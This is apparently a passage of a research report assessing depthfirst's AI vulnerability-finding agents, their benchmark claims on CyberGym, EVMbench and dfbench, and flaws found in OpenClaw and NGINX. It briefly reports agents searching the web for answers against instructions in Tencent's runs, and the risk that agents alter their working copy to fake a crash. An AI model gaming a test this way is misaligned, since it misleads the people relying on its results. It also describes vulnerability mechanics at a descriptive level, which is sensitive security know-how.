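Wang and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, released CyberGym in June 2025. Developers had already repaired all 1,507 of its flaws. The agent gets the source code from before the repair and must produce a proof of concept, in this case an input that makes the program crash. CyberGym has four levels, which differ in how much else the agent gets:

- Level 0: nothing but the code.
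- Level 1: a short description of the flaw, typically about 24 words.
- Level 2: the description and the crash report from a known proof of concept.
- Level 3: all of that, plus the patch and the repaired code.

The public leaderboard ranks Level 1 results, including depthfirst's 53%. At Level 1, the agent might get a description of an image viewer that uses the width written in a file without checking it, and so reads past the end of its memory. The agent has to find the faulty code, often among hundreds of thousands of lines, and build an image file that triggers the error. It succeeds if the file crashes the old program but not the repaired one.

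This task is difficult, but someone has already found and described the flaw. The closest step in depthfirst's product is checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Level 1 tests that skill on memory errors, mostly in C and C++. It does not measure recall, and it includes nothing like the flaw in the shop's invoice page, which never causes a crash.

Wang and colleagues chose reproduction as the main task because discovery is hard to score fairly. A search for unknown flaws depends so much on luck that earlier research on fuzzing recommended 30 runs of 24 hours each for a single comparison. The two skills seem to improve together. In Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), Sonnet 4.5 reproduced more of the known flaws than the older Sonnet 4 and also came across new flaws in 5% of cases, compared with about 2% for Sonnet 4.

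### How depthfirst reached 53%

depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* describes the experiment. The company's engineers tuned the system on 50 of the tasks, then tested it on about 1,320 others. They published a score for each stage.

| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
| First version, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% |
| First version, with OpenAI's GPT-5 | 30% |
| More information about the test | 38% |
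| Feedback from inside the running program | 41% |
| A separate agent to prepare that feedback | 48% |
| Helper agents for small jobs | 51% |

The extra information stopped the agents from giving up early. After a failed attempt, they had tended to conclude that the test was broken. Feedback from the running program could show them why an attempt had failed, but they seldom used it until the engineers dedicated one agent to doing so.

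The finished system scored 53% on the 1,320 test tasks. With that many tasks, chance would typically shift the score by only about 1.4 points (the standard error). depthfirst also ran every final input on the original program, because its agents could edit their working copy and might have altered it to make it crash.

The scores in the table are much less certain. depthfirst says the 22% and 30% come from the 50 tuning tasks, and its account implies that the later scores do too. On 50 tasks, the standard error is about 7 points. The steps from 38% to 41% and from 48% to 51% each mean solving only one or two more tasks, which could easily be chance. Since 41% and 51% of 50 are not whole numbers, the company probably rounded loosely or averaged several runs. The result on fresh tasks shows that the changes worked together, but not how much each one contributed.

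### The choice of baseline

Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5's score as 28.9%, which would make the improvement 83%. The test conditions matter more than the rounding. Anthropic allowed the model one attempt and $2 of computing per task, to match the public leaderboard's rules. With 30 attempts per task, for about $45, the model succeeded on 66.7% of the tasks. depthfirst did not publish what its system spent. Running several agents on each task may well have cost more than $2, in which case some of the 25-point gain came from a bigger budget.

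Some of the gain also came from the switch to GPT-5. A fairer baseline for depthfirst's harness would be GPT-5 in an ordinary harness. Wizwand's *Security Analysis on CyberGym*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists GPT-5 at 39.4% in the general-purpose harness OpenHands. If that figure is right, depthfirst's harness improved on it by about 35%, which is still a good result for a small company.

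depthfirst was open about the main weakness. A footnote to its article says the score "isn't one-to-one comparable" with those of more general agents, because the company designed the system for CyberGym. It also left out about 130 tasks whose software was less convenient to run, though this matters little. If the system had failed all of them, its score would still have been about 48%.

The January announcements left out these caveats. depthfirst credited the result to "the company's model", although the published experiment used OpenAI's. The press release also called the 90% an improvement "over its previous benchmarks", which sounds like progress over depthfirst's own earlier results. Compared with depthfirst's first version, the improvement would be about 77% with GPT-5 or 140% with Sonnet 4.5. Accel described the gain as one "over comparable systems", which is closer to the actual calculation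 but hard to reconcile with the footnote.

### How long the lead lasted

depthfirst had lost most of its lead by the time it announced its funding in January. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 (*System Card*, 2025) and reported a CyberGym score of about 50%. Within two months, Anthropic had gained nearly as many points with a new model as depthfirst had gained over Sonnet 4.5 with its whole system. depthfirst added a note to its article, arguing that the gains from better models and better harnesses add up and that its system could simply adopt the new model.

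Scores kept rising in 2026. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached 67% on the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Claude Mythos Preview, the subject of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), scored 83.1% in April. In June, an updated version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber reached 85.6%, according to CyberMaterial. By late August, at least six systems had passed 90%, including Microsoft's at 91.0%, and the security company TrendAI (2026) announced a first-place score of 97%.

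These later results support depthfirst's argument that a harness can improve a good model's performance. In mid-2026, Tencent solved 84.0% of the tasks by running GLM-5.1 in its own multi-agent system, while the model's developer, Zhipu AI, had reported 68.7% using Claude Code. TrendAI relied mainly on Opus 4.6, an older model by August, yet scored more than 12 points higher than the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5.

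TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym* goes much further, claiming that a better model adds a few percentage points and a better system adds 50. Anthropic's results don't support that. Its best score rose from 28.9% to 83.1% in about six months, with one attempt per task each time. Improvements to its harness may have helped, but three generations of stronger models surely account for much of the rise.

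A harness can therefore give a company an advantage, but the advantage from any particular harness doesn't last long. Rivals can adopt the same ideas. Tencent's agents, like depthfirst's, could test and debug the vulnerable program directly. A harness also loses some of its value as models improve, because instructions to continue after a failed attempt matter less for a model that does so anyway. To stay ahead, depthfirst would have to keep rebuilding its system around new models. It may be able to, but the 53% result from 2025 isn't evidence that it has.

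### What a score above 90% means

TrendAI developed its system over 60 rounds. The system stores what it learns from each solved task and reuses it on related ones, and about 30% of its successful proofs needed no language model. Reusing experience is a sensible way to test software, but it makes TrendAI's 97% a poor guide to how the system would do on an unfamiliar program. depthfirst's 53% is more reliable in this respect because the company kept its test tasks separate from those it used for tuning.

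An agent with internet access may also look up a flaw, since all of them are public. Tencent told its agents not to, then reviewed the successful runs and discarded and repeated 127 runs in which agents had searched anyway. It also lowered its first score, 85.1%, after discussions with the CyberGym team, because part of the run had used feedback that the rules don't allow. depthfirst doesn't mention internet access in its account of its experiment.

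In August 2026 depthfirst called on the industry to stop using Level 1 as its main measure of security skill. The company's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* argues that some of the remaining failures come from faulty tasks, such as descriptions that don't match the patch. The difference between 90% and 95% may then reflect tuning to the benchmark more than ability. depthfirst had a commercial reason to prefer another test, since it had advertised its own Level 1 score in January and many rivals had since beaten it. The argument is still sound, and the problem extends beyond CyberGym. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reported in July that frontier models were outgrowing the benchmarks built to measure them.

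However, faulty tasks can't explain much of depthfirst's own failure rate. In 2025 the company blamed them for part of the 47% of tasks that its system failed, but TrendAI's score suggests that nearly all the tasks can be solved.

### CyberGym-E2E

depthfirst recommends a newer benchmark from the same Berkeley group. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, assembled 920 flaws from 139 projects and withheld the descriptions. The agent has to find a flaw by itself, prove it with an input that crashes the program, and write a patch. The patch must stop the crash without breaking the project's own tests. Any real flaw counts as a success, and the researchers separately record how often the agent repaired the particular one they had selected.

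They also ran an easier version in which the agent starts with a proof of concept and a crash report and only has to write the patch. The table gives the results with a limit of $10 and 90 minutes per task. Opus 4.5 was tested on an earlier set of 615 tasks, so its row is only roughly comparable with the others.

| Model | Patches a flaw it is given | Finds and patches any flaw | Finds and patches the selected flaw |
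|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |

Opus 4.5 could reproduce about half of the CyberGym flaws when given a description of them, but on the other benchmark, without a description, it found and patched the selected flaw in fewer than one task in twelve. This comparison is also rough because the two benchmarks use different tasks and budgets, but the gap is wide enough to show how much a Level 1 description helps the agent.

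The last column understates what the agents could find, because they can stop after one flaw. Berkeley RDI's newsletter, *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), suggests telling them to keep searching. The spending limit also affects the results. Without it, Opus 4.6 found and patched at least one flaw in 62.6% of the tasks and the selected flaw in 26.2%.

The harness made a difference here too. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 10.6% of the tasks in Claude Code and 5.4% in OpenHands. OpenHands used up its budget reading whole files, while Claude Code searched for the relevant lines. But newer models made a larger difference. The best score for finding and patching any flaw rose from 22.6% among the late-2025 models to 65.9% among those of early 2026, all of them running in their developers' own harnesses.

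Some of the successful patches only blocked the crash where it appeared and left the underlying mistake in place. A poor fix could pass depthfirst's repeated attack in the same way. The benchmark covers only memory errors in C and C++, and it does not count false positives. depthfirst wants future tests to include the number of false positives for each confirmed flaw, which would matter a great deal to its customers.

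Another way to guard against tuning is to keep the tasks private. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests finding and patching flaws, does this. On 5 November 2026 a model listed as Wonder led with 80.4%, followed by two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with 78.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 77.9%. GPT-6 Sol cost $1.34 per task, compared with $3.66 for Wonder. depthfirst wrote in August that it had built a test similar to CyberGym-E2E for its own use and planned to publish more about its method.

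## Does training its own models give depthfirst an advantage?

The system depthfirst tested on CyberGym ran on an OpenAI model. The company introduced its own model, dfs-mini1, in March 2026 and a second, dfs-large1, in July. It gives three reasons for training them.

depthfirst's executives claim two advantages, cost and focus. Mithani, the chief executive, said that a model optimised for one task can do for $1,000 what Anthropic's Mythos does for $10,000, according to Forbes. Michi, the chief technology officer, argued in the March press release, which CIO Influence reprinted, that owning the training lets a company optimise for what matters in its field, which for depthfirst means finding and verifying vulnerabilities.

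The third reason is independence. depthfirst's *Why Defenders Can't Bet on One Model* describes how one of the most advanced security models was available only to selected organisations, then behaved differently for different users, then fell under export controls. A customer who relied on that model could suddenly lose its protection. But depthfirst already avoids depending on one supplier by using several. Its harness sends each task to whichever model the company rates best, and depthfirst concedes in the same essay that this won't always be its own. As a source of independence, dfs-mini1 and dfs-large1 are therefore a reserve in case the other suppliers restrict access too.

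### How depthfirst trained dfs-mini1

depthfirst started from gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download and run. It then used reinforcement learning, which depthfirst's *Training State of the Art Vulnerability Discovery Agents through Reinforcement Learning* describes. The company ran thousands of sandboxes, which are sealed-off test environments, and each one held a program that human auditors had examined in the past. The model explored the program by typing commands and reported the flaws it suspected. An attempt that found more of the auditors' flaws earned a higher reward, and the training made such attempts more likely.

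The engineers imposed two limits. First, the model could process only about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, far fewer than gpt-oss-120b can handle. Large programs run to millions of lines, so the model had to stop periodically, summarise what it had learned and continue from the summary. As training went on, it took more steps, summarised more often and wrote shorter summaries. depthfirst thinks the limit may have helped, because language models reason less well as their input gets longer. This remains a guess, since depthfirst does not describe a comparison run with a higher limit.

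Second, the engineers discouraged the model from installing other tools. It had kept trying to install Slither, a static analyser, and then focused on Slither's alerts, almost all of which were false positives.

### Smart contracts and EVMbench

The programs in the training set were smart contracts, which run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in agreement. A smart contract can hold money and pay it out under its own rules. A lending contract, for example, accepts deposits and makes loans without bank staff. Smart contracts routinely secure more than $100 billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026). A thief who finds a flaw may empty a contract before anyone can repair it, and nobody can normally reverse the payments. Developers therefore pay for audits before launch, either from a firm or through contests in which independent auditors compete to find flaws.

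EVMbench turns the results of such audits into a test. OpenAI built it with Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, and released it in February 2026. OpenAI counts 117 serious flaws in it, drawn from 40 audits, though outside researchers who have worked with it count 120. It has separate tasks for finding flaws, repairing them and exploiting them on a private blockchain, and depthfirst used only the task for finding them.

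In the detection task, an agent gets a project's code and writes a report. A language model compares the report with the auditors' list, and the agent's score is its recall, the share of listed flaws it found. The score doesn't reflect precision. OpenAI explains that when an agent reports something the auditors didn't, there is no reliable way to tell whether it is a real flaw they missed or a false positive. An agent can therefore report every suspicion it has without lowering its score.

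### Eight runs pooled

depthfirst ran dfs-mini1 eight times on each project and counted a flaw as found if any of the eight runs reported it. Scored this way, depthfirst says, dfs-mini1 found more than any of the frontier models tested, at a total cost 10 to 30 times lower. Two things kept the cost down. The runs were short, and gpt-oss-120b is cheap, at $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written. The funding announcement shortened the result to a statement that dfs-mini1 had outperformed frontier models at 10 to 30 times lower cost, as depthfirst put it there.

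The company does not make clear whether the frontier models also had eight runs. If they had one each, a single run of dfs-mini1 cost between 1/80 and 1/240 as much as a rival's. Comparing eight cheap runs with one expensive run is a reasonable way to judge value for money, but a poor way to judge which model is better at finding flaws.

Pooling also adds false reports, a drawback that EVMbench doesn't measure. Suppose a contract has 10 flaws, and each run of a model produces 20 reports, 3 of which describe real flaws. Some of the flaws turn up in several runs.

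| | One run | Eight runs pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 20 | 160 |
| Different flaws found | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Reports that are false positives | 17 | 136 |
| Time to check the false positives | 3 to 6 hours | 23 to 45 hours |

On EVMbench, this model's score would rise from 30% to 70%. The times assume that each report takes 10 to 20 minutes, the range developers at Tencent gave. Software could merge duplicate reports, which would help because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but the list would still be long.

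These numbers are invented, and depthfirst doesn't say how many reports dfs-mini1 filed. It says training made the model report significantly more vulnerabilities per task, and that the effect grew as training continued. One would expect this, because the reward increased for each listed flaw the model reported and didn't decrease for wrong reports. depthfirst acknowledges that the false positives "eventually need to be filtered out". The 10-to-30-times figure covers the tokens spent on searching. Filtering also costs money, whether a person or another model does it, and there is more to filter when a model files more reports.

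depthfirst also describes dfs-mini1 as Pareto optimal on cost and performance, meaning that no other agent in the test was both cheaper and better. This is a weak claim for a very cheap model. The cheapest agent in any test meets the definition automatically, however few flaws it finds.

### Beyond smart contracts

Most of depthfirst's named customers make ordinary business software, so it matters whether the training also helps there. The company tested dfs-mini1 on Deep Vulnerable Hard, an internal benchmark built from past CVEs of many kinds and in several programming languages. The model did considerably better than gpt-oss-120b without this training, even with tools and a harness not used in its training.

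The explanation depthfirst offers is plausible, because in both smart contracts and web applications the agent has to follow data from an outsider through the program and notice where a check is missing. The company's own example is insecure direct object references, the type of flaw in the shop's invoice page. But the comparison was between two versions of the same model. It indicates that the training helped, but doesn't show whether dfs-mini1 can match a frontier model on a web application.

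The training also covered only half of what Michi described, since it rewarded the model for detecting flaws but not for verifying them. depthfirst said verification was the next step and hoped that a model that had to prove its findings would report fewer false ones.

### Criticism of EVMbench

OpenZeppelin (2026), which maintains a widely used library of smart-contract code and sells audits, published a review of EVMbench within two weeks of its release. One of the two problems it raised is that the models may have been trained on the answers, because most of the audits are public and date from 2024 and 2025. EVMbench cuts off web access during the test, but that can't remove what a model has already learned.

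OpenZeppelin then looked at the most recent audits, which models were least likely to have memorized, and judged at least four of the listed flaws invalid. One of them supposedly let a trader cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds. According to OpenZeppelin, the first cancellation erases the order's owner, and the contract blocks cancellation of any order without an owner. An agent that correctly left this flaw out of its report would lose a point.

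Four errors among 120 flaws is only about 3%, but OpenZeppelin checked just part of the list, and small errors can matter when scores are close. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested 26 combinations of model, harness and settings on the same 120 flaws. Ten found between 31 and 35 flaws, so four wrong entries could put those ten in almost any order. Claude Opus 4.6 led by a wide margin, with 57 (47.5%).

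Peng and Wu are at Zhejiang University, and Zhou is at BlockSec, a blockchain security firm. To deal with the memory problem, they collected 22 real thefts, each involving one flaw, that took place after mid-February 2026, when every model in their study had already been released. They tested eight agents on these incidents, and five of those agents appear here. The percentages in the last column leave out incidents they could not grade.

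| Agent | 120 flaws from audits | Recent thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high effort | 22.5% | 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 55.0% |
| GLM-5 | 20.8% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with extra tools | 37.5% | 30.0% |

Seven of the eight agents did better on the thefts than on EVMbench, which suggests that their EVMbench scores did not come mainly from memory. The thefts may be easier, though, since a thief had already found every flaw in that set, so memory may still have raised the EVMbench scores. But the table shows no sign of a large effect, and Peng and colleagues say they have no direct evidence of memorisation.

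The rankings were unstable. Gemini 3.1 Pro with extra tools came second on the audit flaws and last on the thefts. Some of this is chance, since the standard error of a score on about 20 incidents is roughly 11 points. The harness may also matter. In five of six comparisons, a model found more flaws when run in OpenCode, an open-source harness, than in its own developer's harness, by 1.7 to 5.0 points. This result is suggestive at best, because most agents ran only once and OpenCode would win at least five of six comparisons about 11% of the time even if neither harness were better.

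These experiments ended on 8 March, before dfs-mini1 came out, but they are still a reason for caution about its result, which comes from one set of contracts. depthfirst also trained dfs-mini1 together with its own harness, so part of any lead may come from the harness. And although depthfirst kept EVMbench's audits out of its training data, gpt-oss-120b may have been trained on them before depthfirst downloaded it.

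Before reporting a flaw, depthfirst's product now tries to trigger it, a test that may reject some real flaws. Peng and colleagues asked five agents to carry out a complete, profitable attack for each of the 22 thefts, on private copies of the blockchain. All 110 attempts failed, so a filter that required a finished attack would have rejected all 22 flaws, although every one was real. Triggering a flaw is easier than profiting from it, however, and agents have improved a good deal since March.

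### dfs-large1 and a benchmark of depthfirst's own

In July, depthfirst evaluated dfs-large1 on part of the detection task in dfbench, a benchmark it wrote, so how useful the model's scores are depends on how good dfbench is. The company presented dfbench on 19 August in *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026) and has since updated it. The current version covers more kinds of software and flaws, so the company warns that its numbers differ from those in the July announcement.

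The benchmark has 253 examples containing 910 known vulnerabilities. Each example is a snapshot of a real open-source project or of several connected ones, and the median repository has 2,169 files. The vulnerabilities span 17 programming languages and 27 classes, from memory errors to mistakes in web applications and smart contracts. The benchmark is much closer to a customer's situation than CyberGym is.

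depthfirst says 57% of the flaws require an agent to connect at least three parts of a system, and 15% require it to connect several repositories. One example concerns Rancher, a program for managing groups of servers. A stranger could crash it because of a combination of decisions in three repositories. One made an address public, another permitted changes through it, and the third contained a function that could call itself without end. A reviewer who read only one of the three would have had little reason to worry.

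An agent takes on three tasks:

- **Detection** measures recall. The agent searches the whole example and has to find as many of the known flaws as it can.
- **Validation** measures precision, on 27 of the examples.
- **Differential analysis** tests whether an agent can keep its findings up to date as the code changes. It gets a list of flaws in an older version and has to say which remain in a newer version, which the developers have repaired, and which are new.

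The score for differential analysis is the average of the agent's recall on the three groups. Suppose ten flaws remain, four are repaired and two are new, and the agent gets nine, two and one of them right. Its recall is 90%, 50% and 50%, so it scores 63%. Counting all the flaws together would give 75% (12 of 16), because the large group of remaining flaws would outweigh its weaker results on the other two.

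depthfirst also tried to stop agents from looking up the answers. It disables the network, removes the project's later history, and deletes references to the repair. It then ran frontier models on every example and dropped those where a model cited the CVE number or named the flaw without opening the faulty file. This catches obvious memorisation. A model that half remembers a flaw and opens the right file first would pass unnoticed.

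### Estimating precision from quiet files

Measuring precision is harder than measuring recall because someone has to decide whether each unexpected report is wrong. OpenAI gave up on measuring precision for EVMbench. depthfirst measures it using files that many people have already searched.

The benchmark uses files in which someone has found and fixed a vulnerability. Each file must come from a project with at least 10,000 stars (user bookmarks) on GitHub, and must have gone nine months since the fix without a change or another reported flaw. depthfirst reasons that a published flaw draws other people to search the same file, so if they find nothing in nine months, there is probably nothing left to find. The benchmark tests agents on the version from before the fix. It counts a report of the known flaw as correct and any other report in that file as a false positive.

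To estimate how often this would be unfair to the agent, depthfirst uses a short formula. Let π be the share of such files that contain a second, hidden flaw at the time of the fix, and let P be the share with no further report by time t. The chance that a quiet file still hides a flaw is

1 − (1 − π) / P(no report by time t).

If π = 0.1 and P = 0.92, then 100 of every 1,000 files contain a second flaw. Searchers report one in 80 files and none in the other 920. Those 920 include all 900 files without a second flaw, because nobody can find a flaw that isn't there. The remaining 20 do contain one, so about 2% of the files with no reported second flaw still have one (20 out of 920).

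depthfirst estimated P from public records of 11,965 fixed vulnerabilities and 425 later reports of another flaw in the same file. It counted a later report only if the change history indicated that the flaw was already there at the time of the fix. Some of the fixes were recent, so nobody knows yet whether a report will follow. The company handled this with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to estimate survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

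No data can supply π, because nobody can count flaws that nobody has found. depthfirst set it at 0.1, called that conservative, and argued that the exact value doesn't matter because the risk falls with time whatever π is. It does fall, but how low it gets depends heavily on π. With P still at 0.92:

| Share of files with a second flaw (π) | Share of quiet files that still hide one |
|---|---|
| 8% | 0% |
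| 10% | 2% |
| 15% | 8% |
| 20% | 13% |

In this example π can't be below 8%, because searchers have already reported second flaws in 8% of the files. A value of 10% therefore assumes that they have found four fifths of the files with second flaws. That is optimistic, given that depthfirst's agents found a flaw in the web server NGINX that had gone unnoticed for 18 years. The company also estimates that the risk in projects with more than 20,000 stars drops below 2% only after about 500 days, nearly twice the waiting period it chose.

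The better evidence comes from manual review. depthfirst's security researchers checked the unexpected findings from the first few runs by tracing each supposed attack through the code and comparing it with the project's own security policy. Correcting the benchmark to match their conclusions changed the measured precision by less than 5%, and further rounds of review found no more real flaws. If those reviews were careful, the quiet files are nearly as free of flaws as the company hoped, whatever the true value of π.

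depthfirst calls the result a reasonable lower bound on precision, since a few of the supposed false positives may be real. This holds only for the files it scores. An agent might file 30 reports on a project, four of them in the chosen file, one of which is the known flaw. Its precision would be 25%, and the other 26 reports would not count. Every chosen file contains at least one real flaw, which most files in a program don't, so an agent's precision across a whole program could be well below its score.

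### More flaws found, more false alarms

The detection chart now shows 20 models, including dfs-large1 and recent models such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It plots cost per task on a scale from $0.30 to $100 and recall on a scale from 20% to 70%, so even the best agents miss a substantial share of the flaws. depthfirst joined the model developers' trusted-access programmes so the models didn't refuse the work.

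In the written discussion, depthfirst says two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, are strong at detection and calls Luna "incredibly cheap for its quality". It considers Grok 4.5 a good compromise between cost and performance. It doesn't compare dfs-large1 with any of these models in the discussion.

The main finding is that models with higher recall had lower precision. GPT-5.6 Sol kept writing down possible flaws and going back to uncertain parts of the code, so it found more real flaws but also reported more false ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash tended to stop after one or two ideas, and a larger share of its reports were correct.

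Many of the false positives sounded convincing. In one case, an agent found that a web framework keeps a single store of ready-made pages for everything running in the same process, and that two applications shared a process in a test. It reported a vulnerability in which one application's pages could appear in the other, but never checked whether anyone runs the software that way outside a test. depthfirst says a human expert would not report such findings, because they depend on unlikely conditions, rest on mistakes about who trusts whom, or involve little potential harm.

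More reasoning made one part of differential analysis worse. When models reasoned for longer about flaws that developers had already fixed, they more often wrongly concluded that the code was still flawed. This would irritate customers, whose engineers would keep getting warnings about work they had finished.

This pattern matters for depthfirst's strategy because dfs-mini1 showed it too. Rewarding a model for recall is relatively easy, but higher recall seems to bring more false positives, whether it comes from specialised training or a stronger general model. To reduce them, depthfirst suggests better harnesses, stronger reasoning and more information about each program. It says the threat models its customers can edit already steer agents much more effectively, but gives no figure.

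### How far to trust dfbench

Like Vals AI, depthfirst keeps its scored examples private to guard against models being tuned to them. However, OpenZeppelin could find four apparent errors in EVMbench only because OpenAI had published it, and nobody outside depthfirst can check dfbench that way. The company's review found missing vulnerabilities, duplicates and scoring mistakes, and some errors probably remain.

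The precision scores are also uncertain. If each of the 27 validation examples were scored as right or wrong, a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 10 points, so two models would have to differ a lot before a buyer could be confident that one was better. Detection scores are much less uncertain because they cover all 910 flaws. Even if one treats the flaws in each example as a single unit, the standard error is about 3 points.

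Unless it says otherwise, depthfirst runs every model in the same in-house harness, so differences in the scores come from the models. But the harness may suit some models better than others. If depthfirst trained dfs-large1 in that harness, as it did dfs-mini1, the model has an advantage that a customer using a different harness wouldn't see.

depthfirst wrote dfbench and sells one of the systems it ranks. It chose the projects, the kinds of flaw and the scoring rules, and it holds both the test examples and the training data for its own model. Outsiders have to trust it to keep the two apart. There is no sign that it has mixed them, and some of what it published is unflattering to the whole field. dfbench is probably a very good way for depthfirst's engineers to check whether their system is improving from month to month, but it is much weaker evidence that dfs-large1 beats a rival's model.

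### How long a cost advantage could last

Lower cost is the company's best-supported reason for training its own models. A small model trained for one job can be far cheaper to run than a frontier model, and a customer that scans its code every day would notice the difference. But the company has to pay for training before it saves anything. If a hypothetical model cost $2 million to train and saved $20 per scan, the company would recover the cost after 100,000 scans. If general-purpose models became cheaper and the saving fell to $5, it would take 400,000 scans.

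General-purpose models are becoming cheaper, as depthfirst's praise of GPT-5.6 Luna suggests, and any competitor can rent Luna without training anything. Other companies are also training models for security. *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026), published the same month that depthfirst announced dfs-large1, presents Microsoft's security model and claims that the model and its harness deliver world-class performance at half the cost of leading models. depthfirst can start from a better open model and retrain whenever someone releases one, but so can its competitors.

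Customer feedback may give depthfirst an advantage that is harder to copy. Past audits list real flaws but not the mistaken reports that auditors rejected, so it is easy to reward a model for recall and hard to penalise it for false positives. depthfirst gets both kinds of example when customers' engineers accept or dismiss its reports. The company says it refines dfbench using customer feedback and synthetic data made to reflect what security teams care about. It doesn't say there whether it also trains its models on the engineers' verdicts, which would need the customers' consent.

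## What flaws has the system found in widely used software?

In 2026 depthfirst's agents found previously unknown flaws in several open-source programs, including the AI assistant OpenClaw, the web server NGINX and the video library FFmpeg. These findings are better evidence than the company's benchmark scores because the software's maintainers checked them. Maintainers have no reason to write or review a patch and ask their users to update for a flaw that isn't real. A model also can't have memorised a flaw that nobody has published. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for testing Anthropic's Mythos model on unknown flaws.

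A maintainer's confirmation doesn't settle how serious a flaw is, though, or how much of the work the agents did.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot, is an assistant that people install on their own machines. It can read and send their messages and operate the computer. More than 100,000 developers already trusted it with this access when depthfirst published *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) on 1 February.

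The flaw was a logic error. OpenClaw's control page accepted a server address from a web link, connected to that server without asking, and sent it the token that proves who the user is. A stranger who received the token could act as that user. The code was spread over three files, and each part looked harmless alone. depthfirst's system found the problem by following the data between them.

By itself, this flaw did not let an attacker run any command, and it did not work against copies of OpenClaw that only the owner's computer could reach, which is how most people run it. Mav Levin, the only early employee with a job title in security, then found a second flaw, a missing check on which websites may connect to the assistant. He combined the two and showed that a single visit to a malicious page could give an attacker control of the computer.

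GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source packages, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 (high). The score reflects Levin's work as well as the system's, because the entry describes their combined result, including the danger to copies of the software that aren't open to the internet.

Ethiack, which sells automated penetration testing, found the same flaw using a different method. Branquinho (2026) reports in *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* that the company's agent started attacking a live copy of OpenClaw from outside at 13:21 UTC on 26 January and had confirmed the flaw by 15:05. Ethiack reported it that evening and proposed a fix the next day. OpenClaw's developers fixed the main code on 28 January and released the fix to users in version 2026.1.29. Ethiack split the work much as depthfirst did, with the agent finding the leaking token and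 the staff working out how to reach private copies.

depthfirst acknowledges that someone else reported the same bug but gives no date for its own report, so the two accounts don't establish who was first. The overlap is good evidence that AI agents can find this kind of flaw. It is weak evidence that depthfirst's agent is better than others, since a rival's agent needed less than two hours and did not start with the source code. OpenClaw was also a new program that had become popular very quickly, so few people had searched it before.

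### NGINX

NGINX is a much harder target because security researchers have studied it for many years. It runs nearly a third of all websites, according to depthfirst's *NGINX Rift*. On 18 April 2026 a researcher at the company started scanning NGINX's source code with an internal system that specialises in low-level software. The system ran for six hours and reported five memory errors. After a brief review, depthfirst sent all five to NGINX on 21 April, and NGINX confirmed four of them three days later. F5, which owns NGINX, published its advisory and released fixed versions on 13 May.

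| Confirmed flaw | What goes wrong | Severity score |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42945 | Writes past the end of a block of memory | 9.2 |
| CVE-2026-42946 | Miscalculates a length, asks for far too much memory and crashes | 8.3 |
| CVE-2026-40701 | Uses memory after releasing it | 6.3 |
| CVE-2026-42934 | Reads just outside a block of memory | 6.3 |

The most serious of the four flaws dates from 2008. When NGINX rewrites a web address, it first measures how much memory the new text will need and then writes the text. With certain settings, the second step followed a different rule and produced longer text than the measurement allowed for. A fuzzer would have needed both the right settings and the right kind of address to trigger the error, which may be why it lasted 18 years.

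*NGINX ngx_http_rewrite_module vulnerability CVE-2026-42945* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post on an open-source security mailing list, quotes F5's advisory, which describes two conditions that limit the danger. First, the server's owner must have set up a particular combination of rewriting rules, which depthfirst calls common but many servers don't have. Second, on most machines an attack only crashes one of NGINX's worker processes, which then restarts. To run their own code, attackers need a machine without address space layout randomisation (ASLR), a protection that puts a program's data at unpredictable positions in memory and is normally switched on in modern operating systems.

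By September, F5 had widened the second condition in its description to also cover attackers who can get around ASLR, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-42945* (2026), a vulnerability database entry. depthfirst had argued in May that this was possible in theory, but its demonstration worked only with ASLR off. In a separate summary for administrators, depthfirst wrote that a single request could achieve "remote code execution" and did not mention ASLR. An administrator who read only that summary would have thought the flaw more serious than the company had shown.

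Experts rated the flaw's severity very differently. F5 gave it 8.1 (high) under an older edition of the standard scoring system and 9.2 (critical) under the newer one, and depthfirst quotes the 9.2. The Linux supplier Red Hat also rated it critical in *CVE-2026-42945*, but noted that the flaw causes only a denial of service if ASLR is on. The open-source nginx project itself lists it as medium. The project probably gave more weight to the conditions required for the worst case than the others did.

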